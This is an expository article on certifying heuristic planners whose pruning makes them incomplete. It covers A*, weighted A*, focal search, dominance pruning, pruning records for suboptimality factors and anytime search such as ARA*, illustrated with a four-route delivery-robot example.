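# Certifying heuristic planners whose solution space is known to be incomplete

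## What does it mean for a planner to search an incomplete set of plans?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. Planners route warehouse robots, schedule factory machines, steer self-driving cars and, more recently, organise the search inside AI agents built on large language models. The number of possible action sequences grows so fast with the size of a problem that few practical planners examine them all. Most are heuristic planners, which estimate how far each situation is from the goal to decide where to search first. Many of these also permanently discard parts of the search space.

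A planner that searches an incomplete set of plans can miss plans that exist. Its designers usually know this and accept it, because the planner is fast and the plans it does return work. This becomes a problem when someone has to certify the planner, say before it controls a vehicle, because the plans it cannot return may include the safe ones.

### States, actions and plans

Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, give the usual definitions in compact form. A state is a finite set of facts, such as "the robot is in room A" and "the left gripper holds ball 1". An action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it), an add list (facts it makes true) and a delete list (facts it makes false). An action *a* is applicable in a state *S* if all its preconditions hold there, and applying it gives

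Result(*S*, *a*) = (*S* ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*).

A planning task consists of a set of actions, an initial state and a set of goal facts. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where every goal fact holds. Each action must be applicable in the state that the previous one produced. Actions can have costs, and a plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs. The *plan space* is the set of all plans that solve the task under the planner's model.

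Even this basic form of planning is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems, so planners use heuristics. A heuristic *h* estimates the remaining cost from each state to the goal. It is *admissible* if the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, as straight-line distance never exceeds the distance by road.

The classic algorithm for using such an estimate is A*. For each partial plan *n*, it adds the cost so far, *g*(*n*), to the estimated remaining cost, *h*(*n*), to get *f*(*n*). It then works as follows.

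1. Put the initial state on a list.
2. Take the entry with the lowest *f* off the list.
3. If its state satisfies the goal, return the path that led there and stop.
4. Otherwise generate every successor, meaning every state that one applicable action leads to. Put each on the list with its own *f*, unless the search has already reached that state at the same cost or less.
5. Return to step 2. If the list is empty, report that no plan exists.

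With an admissible heuristic, the first plan A* returns has the lowest possible cost. Suppose A* is about to return a plan of cost 10 although a plan of cost 9 exists. Some partial version of the cheaper plan must then be on the list, with an *f* of at most 9 because *h* never overestimates, so A* would have taken it first. This argument depends on step 4 generating *every* successor. If step 4 omits one that the cheaper plan runs through, A* may return the plan of cost 10.

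### Soundness, completeness and optimality

A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns is valid under its model. It is *complete* if it always finds a plan when one exists under its model, and *optimal* if no plan has a lower cost than the one it returns. Greedy best-first search, which orders the list by *h* alone, is complete on a finite set of states but can return a high-cost plan.

A planner can be sound without being complete. *Automating Thought of Search* (Cao, Katz and colleagues) describes a search using a goal test and a successor generator, which lists the possible transitions from a state. The generator is sound if every transition it lists is real, and complete if it lists every real transition. When the generator and the goal test are both sound, any path from the start to a goal is a genuine solution, even if the generator omits some transitions. Even a program that answers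 "no plan found" to every task is sound, since it never returns a bad plan. Concluding that "no plan exists" requires completeness as well.

Some planners that use language models guarantee valid plans, while others do not. The system in *Inspire or Predict?* (2025) uses a language model to suggest how to split up a large task, but a conventional planner solves each piece. The final plan is therefore always valid, but the system is complete only if the splitting ends in pieces the planner can solve. *Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) found that recent methods for planning with language models tended to guarantee neither validity nor completeness.

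Completeness guarantees that a planner will find a plan if one exists, but not which plan. A complete planner may discard any number of others, as A* does when it finds two paths to the same state and drops the one with the higher total weight. A planner's *retained space* is the part of the plan space that it could still return after all its restrictions. A planner is incomplete if its retained space can be empty when the plan space is not.

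### How plans go missing

**Discarded successors.** Beam search proceeds through the possible states layer by layer and keeps only a fixed number of the most promising entries in each layer. That makes it quick and light on memory. Thomas, Wissow and colleagues, in *Bounded-Suboptimal Beam Search*, note that it often performs well but is incomplete in most settings and runs into problems where there are dead ends, states from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. Wilt, in *Informed Backtracking Beam Search*, describes a robot that must reach a given position and speed within the limits of its acceleration and turning circle. Some of its states still have successors but no goal anywhere beneath them. If such states fill the beam, the search ends with nothing, however many good routes the discarded entries led to. (Some later versions keep the discarded entries and come back to them.)

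Hoffmann and Nebel's planner, FF, discards successors by a subtler rule. It estimates the distance to the goal by solving a simplified task in which actions never make anything false. It then keeps only the successors reached by *helpful* actions, which are those that are applicable now and achieve something the simplified solution needs at its first step. For example, a robot in room A that holds a ball in each gripper and has to deliver both to room B could move to B or drop either ball, but only the move is helpful. On one large job-scheduling task, the states that FF examined had 523,030 successors, and the rule kept 7,663 of them, about 1.5 percent.

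Hoffmann and Nebel also constructed a six-action task in which the rule removes every solution. Fact B holds at the start, and the goal is to have both A and B. One action achieves A directly but destroys B. Another achieves A without destroying B, but it needs a preparatory action first, so these two actions together solve the task. The other three actions offer the same choice for B, where the direct action destroys A. Since the simplified task ignores the facts that actions destroy, its solution always uses the direct action, and the preparatory action never counts as helpful. With only helpful actions allowed, the search can only move back and forth between "B alone" and "A alone", and it never reaches the goal.

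A planner can prune without losing any plans by enforcing "necessary orders". *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) defines these as orders between two facts that every possible action sequence obeys. For example, a block must be clear before a robot arm can hold it. The paper also defines "reasonable orders", which avoid wasted effort but which some or even all plans may violate. Deciding whether an order is necessary is PSPACE-complete, so proving that pruning is harmless can be as hard as planning itself.

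A heuristic can assign a state an infinite estimate, meaning that the goal can't be reached from it, and the search then drops the state. Some heuristics do this to states from which the goal is reachable. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Malte Helmert, 2011) describes this problem in a planner whose main heuristic solves small fragments of the task by a quick, incomplete method. Helmert considered wrong infinite estimates rare, had never seen them make the planner fail on a solvable task, and let it treat states with infinite estimates as dead ends. But if every remaining state has an infinite estimate, the planner runs a reliable check of whether they are dead ends. If the check doesn't confirm this, the search restarts with FF's heuristic, whose infinite estimates can be trusted.

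The failure turned up later with a close relative of that heuristic. In April 2022 a user, Logan (2022), filed the bug report *lazy_greedy([hcea]) fails where lazy_greedy([hff]) and astar(blind()) succeed*. The planner solved a sliding-tile puzzle with FF's heuristic, and with practically no heuristic at all, but failed with hcea. Helmert replied that this was known behaviour, and wished the planner's output would state that "no solution found" does not imply "no solution exists".

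A planner can miss a workable route because it considers only a coarse set of options. A car can turn its wheels to any angle within their range, but a planner needs a finite list of manoeuvres and usually a grid. On a map with one-metre cells, for example, every cell in an 80-centimetre-wide passage may also overlap a wall. The planner then marks all of those cells as blocked and finds no route for a half-metre-wide robot that would fit through. Hybrid A*, a method for vehicles included in the robot navigation software Nav2, tracks exact positions within cells and so produces drivable paths. But it merges positions that fall in the same cell, and may drop the only one from which the vehicle could have made the next turn.

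Some motion planners pick positions at random and try to connect them. Suppose the only way through a building is a doorway that takes up a thousandth of the map. The chance that 1,000 independent samples all miss the doorway is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. With 5,000 samples, it is below 1 percent. Many such planners are "probabilistically complete", meaning that if a plan exists, the chance of finding one approaches certainty as the number of samples increases, but no finite number guarantees it.

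When a language model supplies the options, no written rule determines which ones are left out. Cao and colleagues had language models write successor generators for the 24 Game, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In one example of their feedback, the code had missed ten of the legal next steps from 1, 1, 4 and 6, including 6 − 4 and 6 ÷ 4. The solution 1 × 1 × 4 × 6 needs none of those ten steps, so a planner with that generator could solve the puzzle, and its correct answer would not reveal the gap. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested fairly small open models and found that working out which actions are applicable was the hardest of the local reasoning tasks.

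A model can also propose a good step and then score it badly. In *PAC-CF*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of making 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8. The model scores three candidate steps at 82, 80 and 76, and a search that keeps the best two drops the third, 8 ÷ 8 = 1. Only that step can still lead to 24 (7 − 1 = 6, and 4 × 6 = 24). Asking the model to score the steps again does not necessarily help, because the error may be systematic. In tests on 50-city travelling-salesman problems, they averaged 16 scores per option. At the decision points they classed as conflicts, keeping the top four options still lost the best continuation 64.4 percent of the time.

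**An incomplete model.** If a planner's model omits the freight lift, no search will produce a plan that uses it. The omission can be as small as a single fact. *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?* (2023) includes a bartending task with a shaker, a glass and two ingredients, whose description lacks facts about the starting situation that any solution needs. A complete planner would correctly report that the task as written has no plan. In the experiment, a language model is prompted to suggest twenty facts that might be missing.

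### What a designer can know in advance

The freight lift case differs from the others because the planner's model lacks the missing plans, so they aren't just overlooked by the search. When a search overlooks plans that solve the task under the model, a complete search of the same model would show that some plan exists, given enough time and memory. No search of the model can find plans that the model leaves out, so finding them requires comparing the model with the world.

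| Source of the gap | What the designer can know before a run | Plans are missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, helpful actions | The rule, but seldom which plans it removes on a new task | Search |
| Heuristic with false dead ends | That the heuristic has this flaw, but not at which states | Search |
| Fixed manoeuvres or grid | The exact list and resolution, so also some of what they exclude, such as gaps below a certain width | Search, or the model if the designer wrote the grid into it |
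| Random sampling | The chance of missing a region of a given size | Search |
| Language-model proposals | Very little without testing | Search |
| Missing actions or facts | Nothing from the model alone | Model |

Sometimes it is unclear whether a plan is missing from the search or from the task description. In *Semantic Partial Grounding via LLMs* (2026), a language model deletes objects, facts and actions that seem irrelevant to the goal before planning begins. The planner may then search the smaller task completely and correctly report that it has no plan, even if the original task has one. Since the designer still has the original task, plans lost through these deletions belong with those missing from the search.

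Incomplete planners remain popular nonetheless. In experiments on ten standard planning domains, *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) reports that soundness matters for performance but completeness is not always necessary. That conclusion is fair if performance means solving many tasks quickly, but it does not carry over to settings where it matters which plan the planner returns.

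### FF's second search

FF deals with its incompleteness by trying twice. The first attempt is a form of hill-climbing: FF searches outward from the current state for the nearest state with a strictly better estimate, adds the path there to its plan, and repeats. It never removes a step it has added. Without helpful-actions pruning, this method always succeeds on tasks that have no dead ends, but deciding whether a task has any is also PSPACE-complete. The pruning can make the method fail even on a task without dead ends, as the six-action example proves.

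So FF runs the fast, pruned search without first trying to find out whether it will succeed. If that search fails, which it usually does quickly, FF discards its progress and starts a greedy best-first search from the initial state with all pruning off. This second search is slower but complete. Hoffmann and Nebel had also tried restarting the hill-climbing with random variations, without convincing results. In the card game Freecell, hill-climbing sometimes reached a position where no card could move, and the second search then found a plan. FF solved four of the five full-sized games, and no other planner in its competition solved any. Completeness still assumes enough time and memory. On two transport domains with limited fuel, FF failed on seven tasks that a rival planner solved.

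FF starts the complete search only when the pruned search finds no plan, which matters a good deal for safety. If the pruned search returns any plan, FF stops without showing what the pruning removed.

### Four routes

An invented example illustrates the possible losses. A delivery robot has four routes to its destination, and for simplicity we assume the risk figures are exact.

| Route | Cost | Chance of harm |
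|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 in 100 |
| B | 10 | 1 in 100 |
| C | 12 | 1 in 50 |
| D | 13 | none |

Suppose first that pruning removes A. The lowest-cost remaining route is B, which raises the robot's cost from 4 to 10 but leaves its risk unchanged.

Now suppose that pruning removes D instead. A planner that minimises cost still returns A, so measuring cost would not reveal that D is missing. But an operator who asks for the safest route gets one with a 1 in 100 chance of harm, even though a harmless one exists. A second search like FF's would not help, because the first search succeeded.

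Finally, suppose the operator rules out any route with a chance of harm above 1 in 1,000. Only D meets this limit. Without D, the planner has nothing to return, and if it reports that no acceptable route exists, the report is false under the planner's own model. The operator would see the same message if D had never existed. This time a complete second search would start and find D, provided the model includes it.

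In all three situations the planner is sound, since every route it returns leads to the destination. Guaranteeing more takes further tools. A *certificate* is a proof, output with an answer, that an independent program can check without trusting the planner. A plan can serve as its own certificate of validity, because a checker can replay its actions one by one. A certificate that no acceptable route exists, however, must cover every route in the model.

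A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the delivery robot, the safety case would have to justify a 1 in 100 chance of harm on route A, and a reviewer could reasonably ask whether anyone had looked for route D.

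## What does a bound on cost still promise when plans are missing?

Many planners that don't always return the cheapest plan still limit how much more their plan can cost. The user picks a *suboptimality bound*, a factor *w* of at least 1, and the planner guarantees a plan that costs at most *w* times as much as the cheapest one. If the cheapest route costs 10 and *w* is 1.5, the planner may return any route that costs up to 15. The standard proofs assume that the search never discards a partial plan it might need. Pruning can break that assumption, and the guarantee then covers less than its wording suggests.

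### Weighted A*

*New Results in Bounded-Suboptimal Search* (Fickert, Gu and Ruml, 2022) describes weighted A* as the best-known algorithm with such a guarantee. It dates from 1970 and differs from A* only in ordering its waiting partial plans by *g* + *w* × *h* (the cost so far plus *w* times the estimated remaining cost) instead of by *f* = *g* + *h*. Multiplying the estimate favours partial plans that seem close to the goal, so the search usually reaches it sooner. A* has to examine every reachable partial plan whose *f*-value is below the cost of the cheapest plan, and there can be many of these even when the heuristic is almost perfect.

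The proof of the bound assumes an admissible heuristic and no negative costs. Let *m* be the cost of the lowest-cost plan and *R* the cost of the plan the search returns.

1. Follow a cheapest plan from its beginning to the first state that the search has not yet expanded (generated the successors of) at the lowest possible cost. There must be one, because the plan ends in a goal state and the search stops when it takes a goal state off the list.
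2. That state is on the list at its lowest possible cost. Either it is the initial state, or the search put it there when it expanded the state before it. Call this entry *n*.
3. Since *h* never overestimates, *f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*) is at most *m*.
4. The search returned another entry, a goal state, instead of taking *n*. The estimate at a goal is zero, so the weighted value of that entry was simply its cost, *R*. As the search always takes the lowest weighted value, *R* is at most *g*(*n*) + *w* × *h*(*n*).

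Putting these together gives

*R* ≤ *g*(*n*) + *w* × *h*(*n*) ≤ *w* × *g*(*n*) + *w* × *h*(*n*) = *w* × *f*(*n*) ≤ *w* × *m*.

The second inequality holds because *w* is at least 1. With *w* = 1, the chain proves that A* is optimal. *Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal Heuristic Search with Consistent Heuristics* (2025) extends the chain to a search that works from the start and the goal at once.

The bound depends on the list always containing some state of the cheapest plan. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, who introduced A* in 1968, assumed part of this without proof. Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger found the gap in *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans*, when they rewrote the proof for finite graphs in Lean 4, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The missing statement was true, but they had to prove it separately. Their verified algorithm also runs as a planner, but it enumerates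 every possible state, so it can handle only tasks with roughly 10 to 20 possible facts. One task with 14 took 24 minutes.

The proofs from 1968 also assume that the heuristic gives a state the same estimate throughout the search. The designers of some planners had simply cited these classic results, even though their planners refine estimates during the search. In *A Formalism for Optimal Search with Dynamic Heuristics*, Christen, Pommerening and colleagues (2025) worked out conditions under which such planners are still optimal. One natural requirement is that the heuristic is admissible at every stage of refinement. The existing approaches they examined fit their framework.

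### Focal search

Weighted A* uses a single heuristic both to guide the search and to support the guarantee. Focal search, introduced in 1982, uses separate information for each. It tracks *L*, the lowest *f*-value on the list, and may expand any partial plan whose *f*-value is at most *w* × *L*. It chooses among these plans by a second estimate, such as the number of steps left.

The proof is shorter than the one for weighted A*. Some state *n* of a cheapest plan is on the list with an *f*-value of at most *m*, so *L*, the lowest value there, is also at most *m*. In other words, *L* is a lower bound on the cost of every plan. When the search selects a goal state, that entry has met the condition for selection, so

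*R* ≤ *w* × *L* ≤ *w* × *m*.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the second estimate, which can be inadmissible or come from a language model, as long as *h* is admissible and *L* is right. *Finding Acceptable Solutions Faster Using Inadmissible Information* (Thayer and Ruml, 2010) presents a planner that separates the two estimates in this way. During the search, it measures how wrong its estimates have been so far, corrects them, and uses the corrected estimates only to decide where to look.

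### Where pruning breaks the proofs

If the planner prunes *n*, step 4 of the proof for weighted A* fails, because the search can return a plan without comparing it with any node that leads to the cheapest plan. In focal search, *L* can rise above *m*, and then the cheapest plan no longer justifies *w* × *L* as a limit. *Probabilistic Focal Search* (Vu Duc, Le Huu and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that *L* never exceeds the cost of the cheapest plan until the search accepts a goal. Ordinary handling of duplicate states satisfies this assumption, but pruning may not.

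The bound still holds relative to the plans that remain. A search with pruning behaves like a search without pruning on a smaller task that contains only the steps the planner kept. The heuristic is still admissible there, because removing steps cannot lower the true remaining cost. Both proofs therefore hold for the smaller task, and the returned plan costs at most *w* times as much as the cheapest plan in the retained space. If the planner decides what to prune during the search, the retained space can differ from run to run, and the bound applies only relative to plans whose steps were all kept in that run.

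The cost gap between the best retained plan and the best plan overall can be any size. A planner with *w* = 1.01 may return a plan with a hundred times the optimal cost if pruning has removed everything better.

### The four routes again

Suppose each of the delivery robot's four routes has a different first leg, and after this leg the planner has the following values.

| Route | Total cost | Chance of harm | *g* | *h* | *f* = *g* + *h* | *g* + 1.5 × *h* |
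|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 1 in 100 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| C | 12 | 1 in 50 | 9 | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| D | 13 | none | 5 | 7 | 12 | 15.5 |

All the estimates are admissible. With all four routes on the list and *w* = 1.5, weighted A* takes A first and returns it.

If the planner has pruned A and D, only B and C are left. C has the lower weighted value, 12 against 14, so the search extends C to the goal at a cost of 12. That is still less than 14, so the planner returns C. This satisfies the bound for the retained space, where the cheapest route is B and the limit is 15. But C costs three times as much as A and is the most dangerous of the four routes.

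If the planner has pruned only D, it returns A. Because A is the cheapest route in the whole plan space, the cost bound holds over that space, but it doesn't limit harm. Keeping D would not have helped. With *w* = 1.5 and a cheapest route of 4, the planner may return only routes that cost up to 6, which excludes D. The user would have to raise *w* to 3.25 before the planner could return D, and even then nothing would make it choose D over A unless harm counted as part of the cost.

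### Pruning that keeps an equally good plan

A planner can prune partial plans and keep its bound over the whole plan space if it discards one only when another is provably at least as good. Suppose two partial plans bring a robot to the same crossing. The first takes five minutes and leaves 60 percent of the battery; the second takes seven minutes and leaves 50 percent. After the first, the robot could normally do anything it could do after the second. The first partial plan therefore *dominates* the second, which the planner can drop.

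*CRAFT* (2026), which plans routes under constraints, states a condition for safely discarding a partial plan that another dominates. The other plan's advantage in time or battery charge must remain an advantage, or at least do no harm, however the route continues. This condition would fail if the next gate let a robot through only between minutes six and eight and the robot could not wait, because arriving too early would mean missing the gate. If neither more nor less of a resource is clearly better, one plan can dominate another only when both have equal amounts of it. A test that misses some dominated plans slows the search but leaves the answer correct.

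*Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026) proves a similar result for planning in surroundings that change over time. It compares arrival times as functions, and one partial plan dominates another only if its arrival time is no later at every point. The lemma guarantees that pruning dominated plans leaves at least one optimal plan, which is enough for the planner to find one.

Such tests become harder when a robot moves through continuous space. Tang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal and Multi-Robot Motion Planning on Graphs of Space-Time Convex Sets*, plan paths among moving obstacles by dividing the free space and time into regions. Two partial paths can enter the same region at different places and moments, so the one that is cheaper so far may not have the cheaper continuation. They prove that their planner returns a path within the chosen factor of the best, whenever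 a path exists, on three assumptions:

- The heuristic is admissible.
- If the search starts with a path already in hand, that path is valid.
- The planner drops a partial path as dominated only if it has kept one whose best completion costs no more.

One test meets the third assumption by considering every place and time at which the dropped path might enter the region. Of two quicker tests, one checks only a single stored entry point, and the other compares arrival times at one sampled position. Both can speed up the search considerably, but the guarantee no longer holds, and they may discard partial paths that lead to a solution. The theorem applies to the search for one robot's path, with limits on speed but not on acceleration. It doesn't guarantee the best joint plan for a team.

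Their planner also prunes in a way that can lose better plans without breaking the bound. Once it has a plan, it drops any partial path whose weighted value is at least that plan's cost. With the values in the table, a planner holding a plan of cost 14 would drop route B, which costs only 10, but 14 is still within the bound of 1.5 × 10. This pruning preserves the bound because the proof for weighted A* shows that the waiting part of a cheapest plan has a weighted value of at most *w* × *m*. The planner can therefore drop that part only if the plan it already has is within the bound.

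None of these tests protects a plan for being safe. If routes C and D met at a junction and C got there at lower cost, a test that compares only cost would correctly drop D, the only harmless route. The cost bound would still hold over the whole plan space.

### Checking a model's advice on what to prune

Proving dominance requires rules worked out for the specific problem. A learned model can instead predict which parts of a search are worth skipping, but its predictions come with no proof. *CASP* (Li and Hai, 2026) uses a separate program to check each prediction before the search acts on it. The paper studies five combinatorial optimisation problems, such as deciding which facilities to open at the lowest total cost. None is a planning problem, but the logic of the paper's theorems also applies to planning.

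Pruning steps have two grades of safety. A step preserves the optimum if at least one best solution survives it, and it is ρ-safe if the best surviving solution costs at most ρ times as much as the best solution before pruning. These factors multiply across successive steps, so two 1.1-safe steps together raise the cost of the best solution by at most 21 percent.

Steps that each preserve an optimum can lose it when combined. Suppose there are two equally good routes, left and right. One proposal removes the left route because the right one remains, and another removes the right route because the left one remains. Each proposal is correct alone, but applying both removes both routes. Li and Hai therefore apply the proposals one at a time and recheck each against what remains, except where every best solution survives.

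If the pruned problem has no solution, or solving it takes too long, the system switches to a conventional algorithm that has its own guarantee. By the main theorem, the final cost is at most the optimum multiplied by the larger of two factors, which are ρ times the solver's guaranteed factor on the pruned problem and the conventional algorithm's guaranteed factor. This holds however bad the model's proposals are, provided that the checker accepts only true statements and the accepted pruning is ρ-safe. The checker verifies the safety level directly for some types of proposal, but for others it verifies only the statement from which the safety level follows.

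Li and Hai tested trained models on problems that differed from the models' training data. Pruning based only on the models' guesses lost up to 26 percent of the optimum, but adding the checker eliminated the loss with the same guesses.

For the delivery robot, pruning A and D raises the lowest cost from 4 to 10, so ρ is 2.5. A search with *w* = 1.5 on the remaining routes would then guarantee a plan within a factor of 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 of the lowest cost in the whole plan space. Route C, at three times the cost of A, is within this bound. It is difficult to establish the 2.5 without first solving the full task. Li and Hai could use existing reduction rules for their five problems, but a planner facing an unfamiliar task may have none.

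### Keeping a record of what the search pruned

A planner that can't justify its pruning can still bound how far its returned plan is from optimal. Whenever it drops a partial plan, it computes the *f*-value and records the lowest one so far. At the end, it takes the smallest of three numbers: the cost of the returned plan, the lowest *f*-value still on the open list, and the lowest *f*-value it pruned. That number is a lower bound on the cost of every plan, and the planner reports the returned plan's cost divided by it.

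The earlier proof needs only a small change. Along a lowest-cost plan, the first state that the search has not expanded at its lowest possible cost is now either on the list or among the pruned states, and in both cases its *f*-value is at most *m*. If there is no such state, the search has returned a lowest-cost plan. The smallest of the three numbers is therefore never above *m*, so the reported factor is never too low.

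When the robot's planner has pruned A and D and returned C, the record contains *f*-values of 3 for A and 12 for D, and route B is still on the list at 10. The lower bound is therefore 3, and the planner divides C's cost of 12 by it to report a factor of 4. The true factor is 3, so the report is loose but correct, whereas the original bound of 1.5 was false over the whole plan space. The user can also see from the report that a much cheaper route may exist. When the planner has pruned only D and returned A, the smallest of the three numbers is A's own cost of 4. The reported factor is 1, which proves that no route is cheaper, including the pruned one.

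Keeping this record takes almost no memory because it is a single number, but the planner needs an admissible estimate for everything it drops. Many fast planners, including FF, use heuristics that can overestimate, so they would have to compute a second, admissible estimate for the record. The user also has to trust that the planner kept the record correctly, unless the planner supplies a lower bound that a separate program can check.

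If a planner uses a rule such as FF's to skip certain successors without generating them, it can record the *f*-value of the partial plan it was extending. That value is a lower bound on the cost of every plan that continues the partial plan, including continuations the search never generated.

This gives a poor result when a language model proposes the successors. Nobody knows which ones it has left out, so there may be a gap at every partial plan the search extended, including the empty one. The record then has to include the initial state, whose *f*-value is just the heuristic's estimate for the whole task. However long the search runs, it can't raise the lower bound above that estimate. If the estimate for the robot's starting point is 2, a planner that returns C can report only a factor of 6. The search contributes only the returned plan to the guarantee, and a tighter bound has to come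 from a better heuristic or from a reason to believe the list of successors is complete.

### What enforcing a bound costs

Reporting a factor afterwards also frees the search from enforcing a bound while it runs. Wissow, Yu and Ruml (2024), in *Tunable Suboptimal Heuristic Search*, measured how much extra work that enforcement takes. They observed that many people use weighted A* to get a decent plan quickly and don't need its guarantee, so they designed Speed*, which offers no bound in advance. Speed* orders partial plans by *g* + *h* plus a multiple of the estimated number of remaining steps, and it normally returns the first plan it generates. Weighted A* instead puts each plan it finds back on the open list and returns it only once nothing on the list has a lower value. Afterwards, Speed* can divide the cost of its plan by the lowest *f*-value on its open list, which gives a valid factor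 because Speed* prunes nothing.

Wissow and colleagues compared Speed* with weighted A*, a newer bounded search from Fickert and colleagues, and several beam searches on five standard benchmarks. They concluded that enforcing a bound slows a search down, and that Speed* often did better than both bounded methods. On sliding-tile puzzles, a beam search matched or beat everything else, but with a beam width of one, beam search solved at most one of the 100 puzzles under each of three ways of assigning costs. Beam searches also did poorly in domains with dead ends.

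However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the guarantee. On puzzles where every move has the same cost, Speed* and weighted A* were indistinguishable, although only weighted A* guarantees a bound in advance. Speed* did better when moves had different costs, where it benefits from counting steps as well as cost. The averages also include only the puzzles that every algorithm solved, which was 54 out of 100 in one of the three settings.

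Enforcing a bound can also delay the first plan. Focal search can't return a plan until *L* reaches *m*/*w*, because any plan it accepted earlier would have to cost less than the cheapest one. If the cheapest plan costs 10 and *w* is 1.25, *L* must first reach 8. The second estimate may lead the search to expand partial plans that don't raise *L*. Vu Duc and colleagues addressed this by having the search expand the partial plan with the lowest *f*-value at random intervals, on 30 percent of its turns in the main experiments. This preserves the guarantee, and the share of sliding-tile runs that found a plan within the limits rose from 44.3 to 83.6 percent. On one puzzle, the number of expansions fell from 444,774 to 43,972. The change helps only when a low *L* is causing the delay. In one example, which involved sorting a stack of pancakes by flipping, *L* was high enough from the start, and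 the change increased the number of expansions from 147 to 177.

Someone who must know before deployment that no plan will cost more than 1.5 times the minimum needs a bound enforced in advance. A factor reported afterwards suits an operator who can reject a plan when its factor is too high and has a fallback.

### Searches that never return

A cost bound applies only to plans that the planner returns, and A* may return none even when a plan exists and the search prunes nothing. Textbook accounts usually describe A* as complete. *A Survey of Parallel A\** (2017), for example, states as a theorem that A* is complete on both finite and infinite graphs. Yousefi, Schmautz and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Perfect?*, proved that A* can be incomplete even with a perfect heuristic, which always gives the exact remaining cost. Behnke and colleagues describe this as a result about infinite graphs,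 so it doesn't conflict with their own proof.

The result concerns hierarchical planning, in which a planner starts with a broad task, such as delivering a parcel, and splits it into smaller tasks until only actions remain. This splitting can cycle. Even a perfect heuristic can fail. Suppose the lowest-cost plan has cost 5, but the planner can also take zero-cost steps, each leading to a new state from which the goal is still 5 away. Every partial plan made of these steps has an *f*-value of 5, the same as the lowest-cost plan, so A* may keep adding them forever.

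Yousefi and colleagues restricted their proof to tasks whose subtasks come in a fixed order. Some algorithm can always determine whether such a task has a plan, so the incompleteness comes from A* itself. They examined all the benchmark domains from the most recent international planning competition. In more than half, A* would be incomplete even with the perfect heuristic if it kept no record of visited states. With a record, it might still be incomplete in roughly 40 percent of cases, depending on the heuristic. They also give an efficient test for the cycles that cause this, so a designer can check a domain for the problem in advance.

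Completeness on infinite graphs needs extra assumptions. Wissow and colleagues prove that Speed* is complete if, among other things, every action costs at least some fixed positive amount and every state has finitely many successors. The minimum action cost rules out infinite paths whose total cost stays finite, either because the steps are free or because their costs shrink too fast.

Even then, the search may run forever if there is no plan to find. *GCS* (2024), which presents a search method for motion planning, acknowledges this in its completeness proof for tasks that have no solution on an infinite graph, and proposes limiting the length of paths. The planner then always stops, but if it reports failure, it has ruled out only the plans within that limit.

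## What is guaranteed when the search is stopped early?

Planners in vehicles and robots usually work to a deadline. An *anytime algorithm* finds a first plan quickly, keeps looking for better ones, and returns its best plan whenever someone interrupts it. Thayer and Ruml (2010), in *Anytime Heuristic Search*, describe its output as a stream of improving solutions that eventually converges on an optimal one. This description combines three guarantees that can hold or fail separately.

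The first guarantee is that the planner has a valid plan when it is interrupted. This holds only once it has found its first plan; before then, the robot has no plan to follow. The second is that later plans never have a higher cost than earlier ones, which a planner can ensure by storing its best plan and replacing it only when it finds one with a lower cost. The third is eventual optimality, which means that the planner returns a plan of the lowest possible cost if given enough time and memory.

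All three can hold even if the planner has not considered a particular plan by the deadline. Suppose the delivery robot's planner first finds route D, which has a cost of 13 and no chance of harm. It then finds route A, which has a cost of 4 and a 1 in 100 chance of harm, and discards D. An operator who interrupts the search before it finds A gets a safer route than one who waits. If the planner finds A first, it may never complete D.

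### Lowering the bound in stages

Anytime Repairing A* (ARA*) runs weighted A* repeatedly, with a smaller *w* each time. In *ARA*, Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun made each stage build on the previous one, because starting from scratch would repeat most of the work. Within a stage, ARA* expands each state at most once. If it later finds a lower-cost path to a state it has already expanded, it saves that state on a separate list for the next stage. Each stage still ends with a plan that costs at most *w* times the minimum.

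ARA* also publishes a bound after each stage. It divides the cost of its plan by the lowest *f*-value on either list, and reports the result or *w*, whichever is smaller. (A result below 1 means the plan is optimal.)

Suppose route A is closed and no longer in the model. The other three routes keep the same values after their first legs, and ARA* uses *w* = 3, then 1.5, then 1.

| *w* | Route extended | Best plan | Lowest *f* still waiting | Published bound |
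|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | C, cost 12 | 10 (route B) | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | none | C, cost 12 | 10 (route B) | 1.2 |
| 1 | B | B, cost 10 | 12 (route D) | 1 |

At *w* = 3, route C has a weighted value of 15, against 26 for both B and D, so the search completes C first. At *w* = 1.5, B's value is 14, which is above the 12 already found for C, so the second stage does no further search. At *w* = 1, B's value falls to 10 and the search completes B.

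An operator who interrupts the search after the first stage gets C, the most dangerous route, with a correct report that it costs at most 1.2 times the minimum. If the operator waits for the proof of optimality, the planner returns B, and the search ends with D still on the list because D costs at least 12 and B costs 10. If the planner had pruned B at the start, the lowest *f*-value on the list after the first stage would have been 12. ARA* would then have reported a bound of 1 for C, which is false over the whole plan space.

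Likhachev and colleagues illustrate the savings on a small grid. ARA* expanded 13 cells at *w* = 2.5, one more at 1.5 and nine more at 1, for a total of 23. Three separate searches would have expanded 48, and a single optimal search 20. On a simulated robot arm with six joints and over three billion states, ARA* found a first plan within about 0.05 seconds, while a search for an optimal plan ran out of memory.

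But the published bound can stay loose for a long time. With a 20-joint arm, ARA* had a plan of cost 657 after 90 seconds and a bound of 14.9, which guaranteed only that no plan costs less than about 44. The time before ARA* finds its first plan is limited because the first search expands each state at most once, but for the 20-joint arm that limit is more than 10²⁶ expansions.

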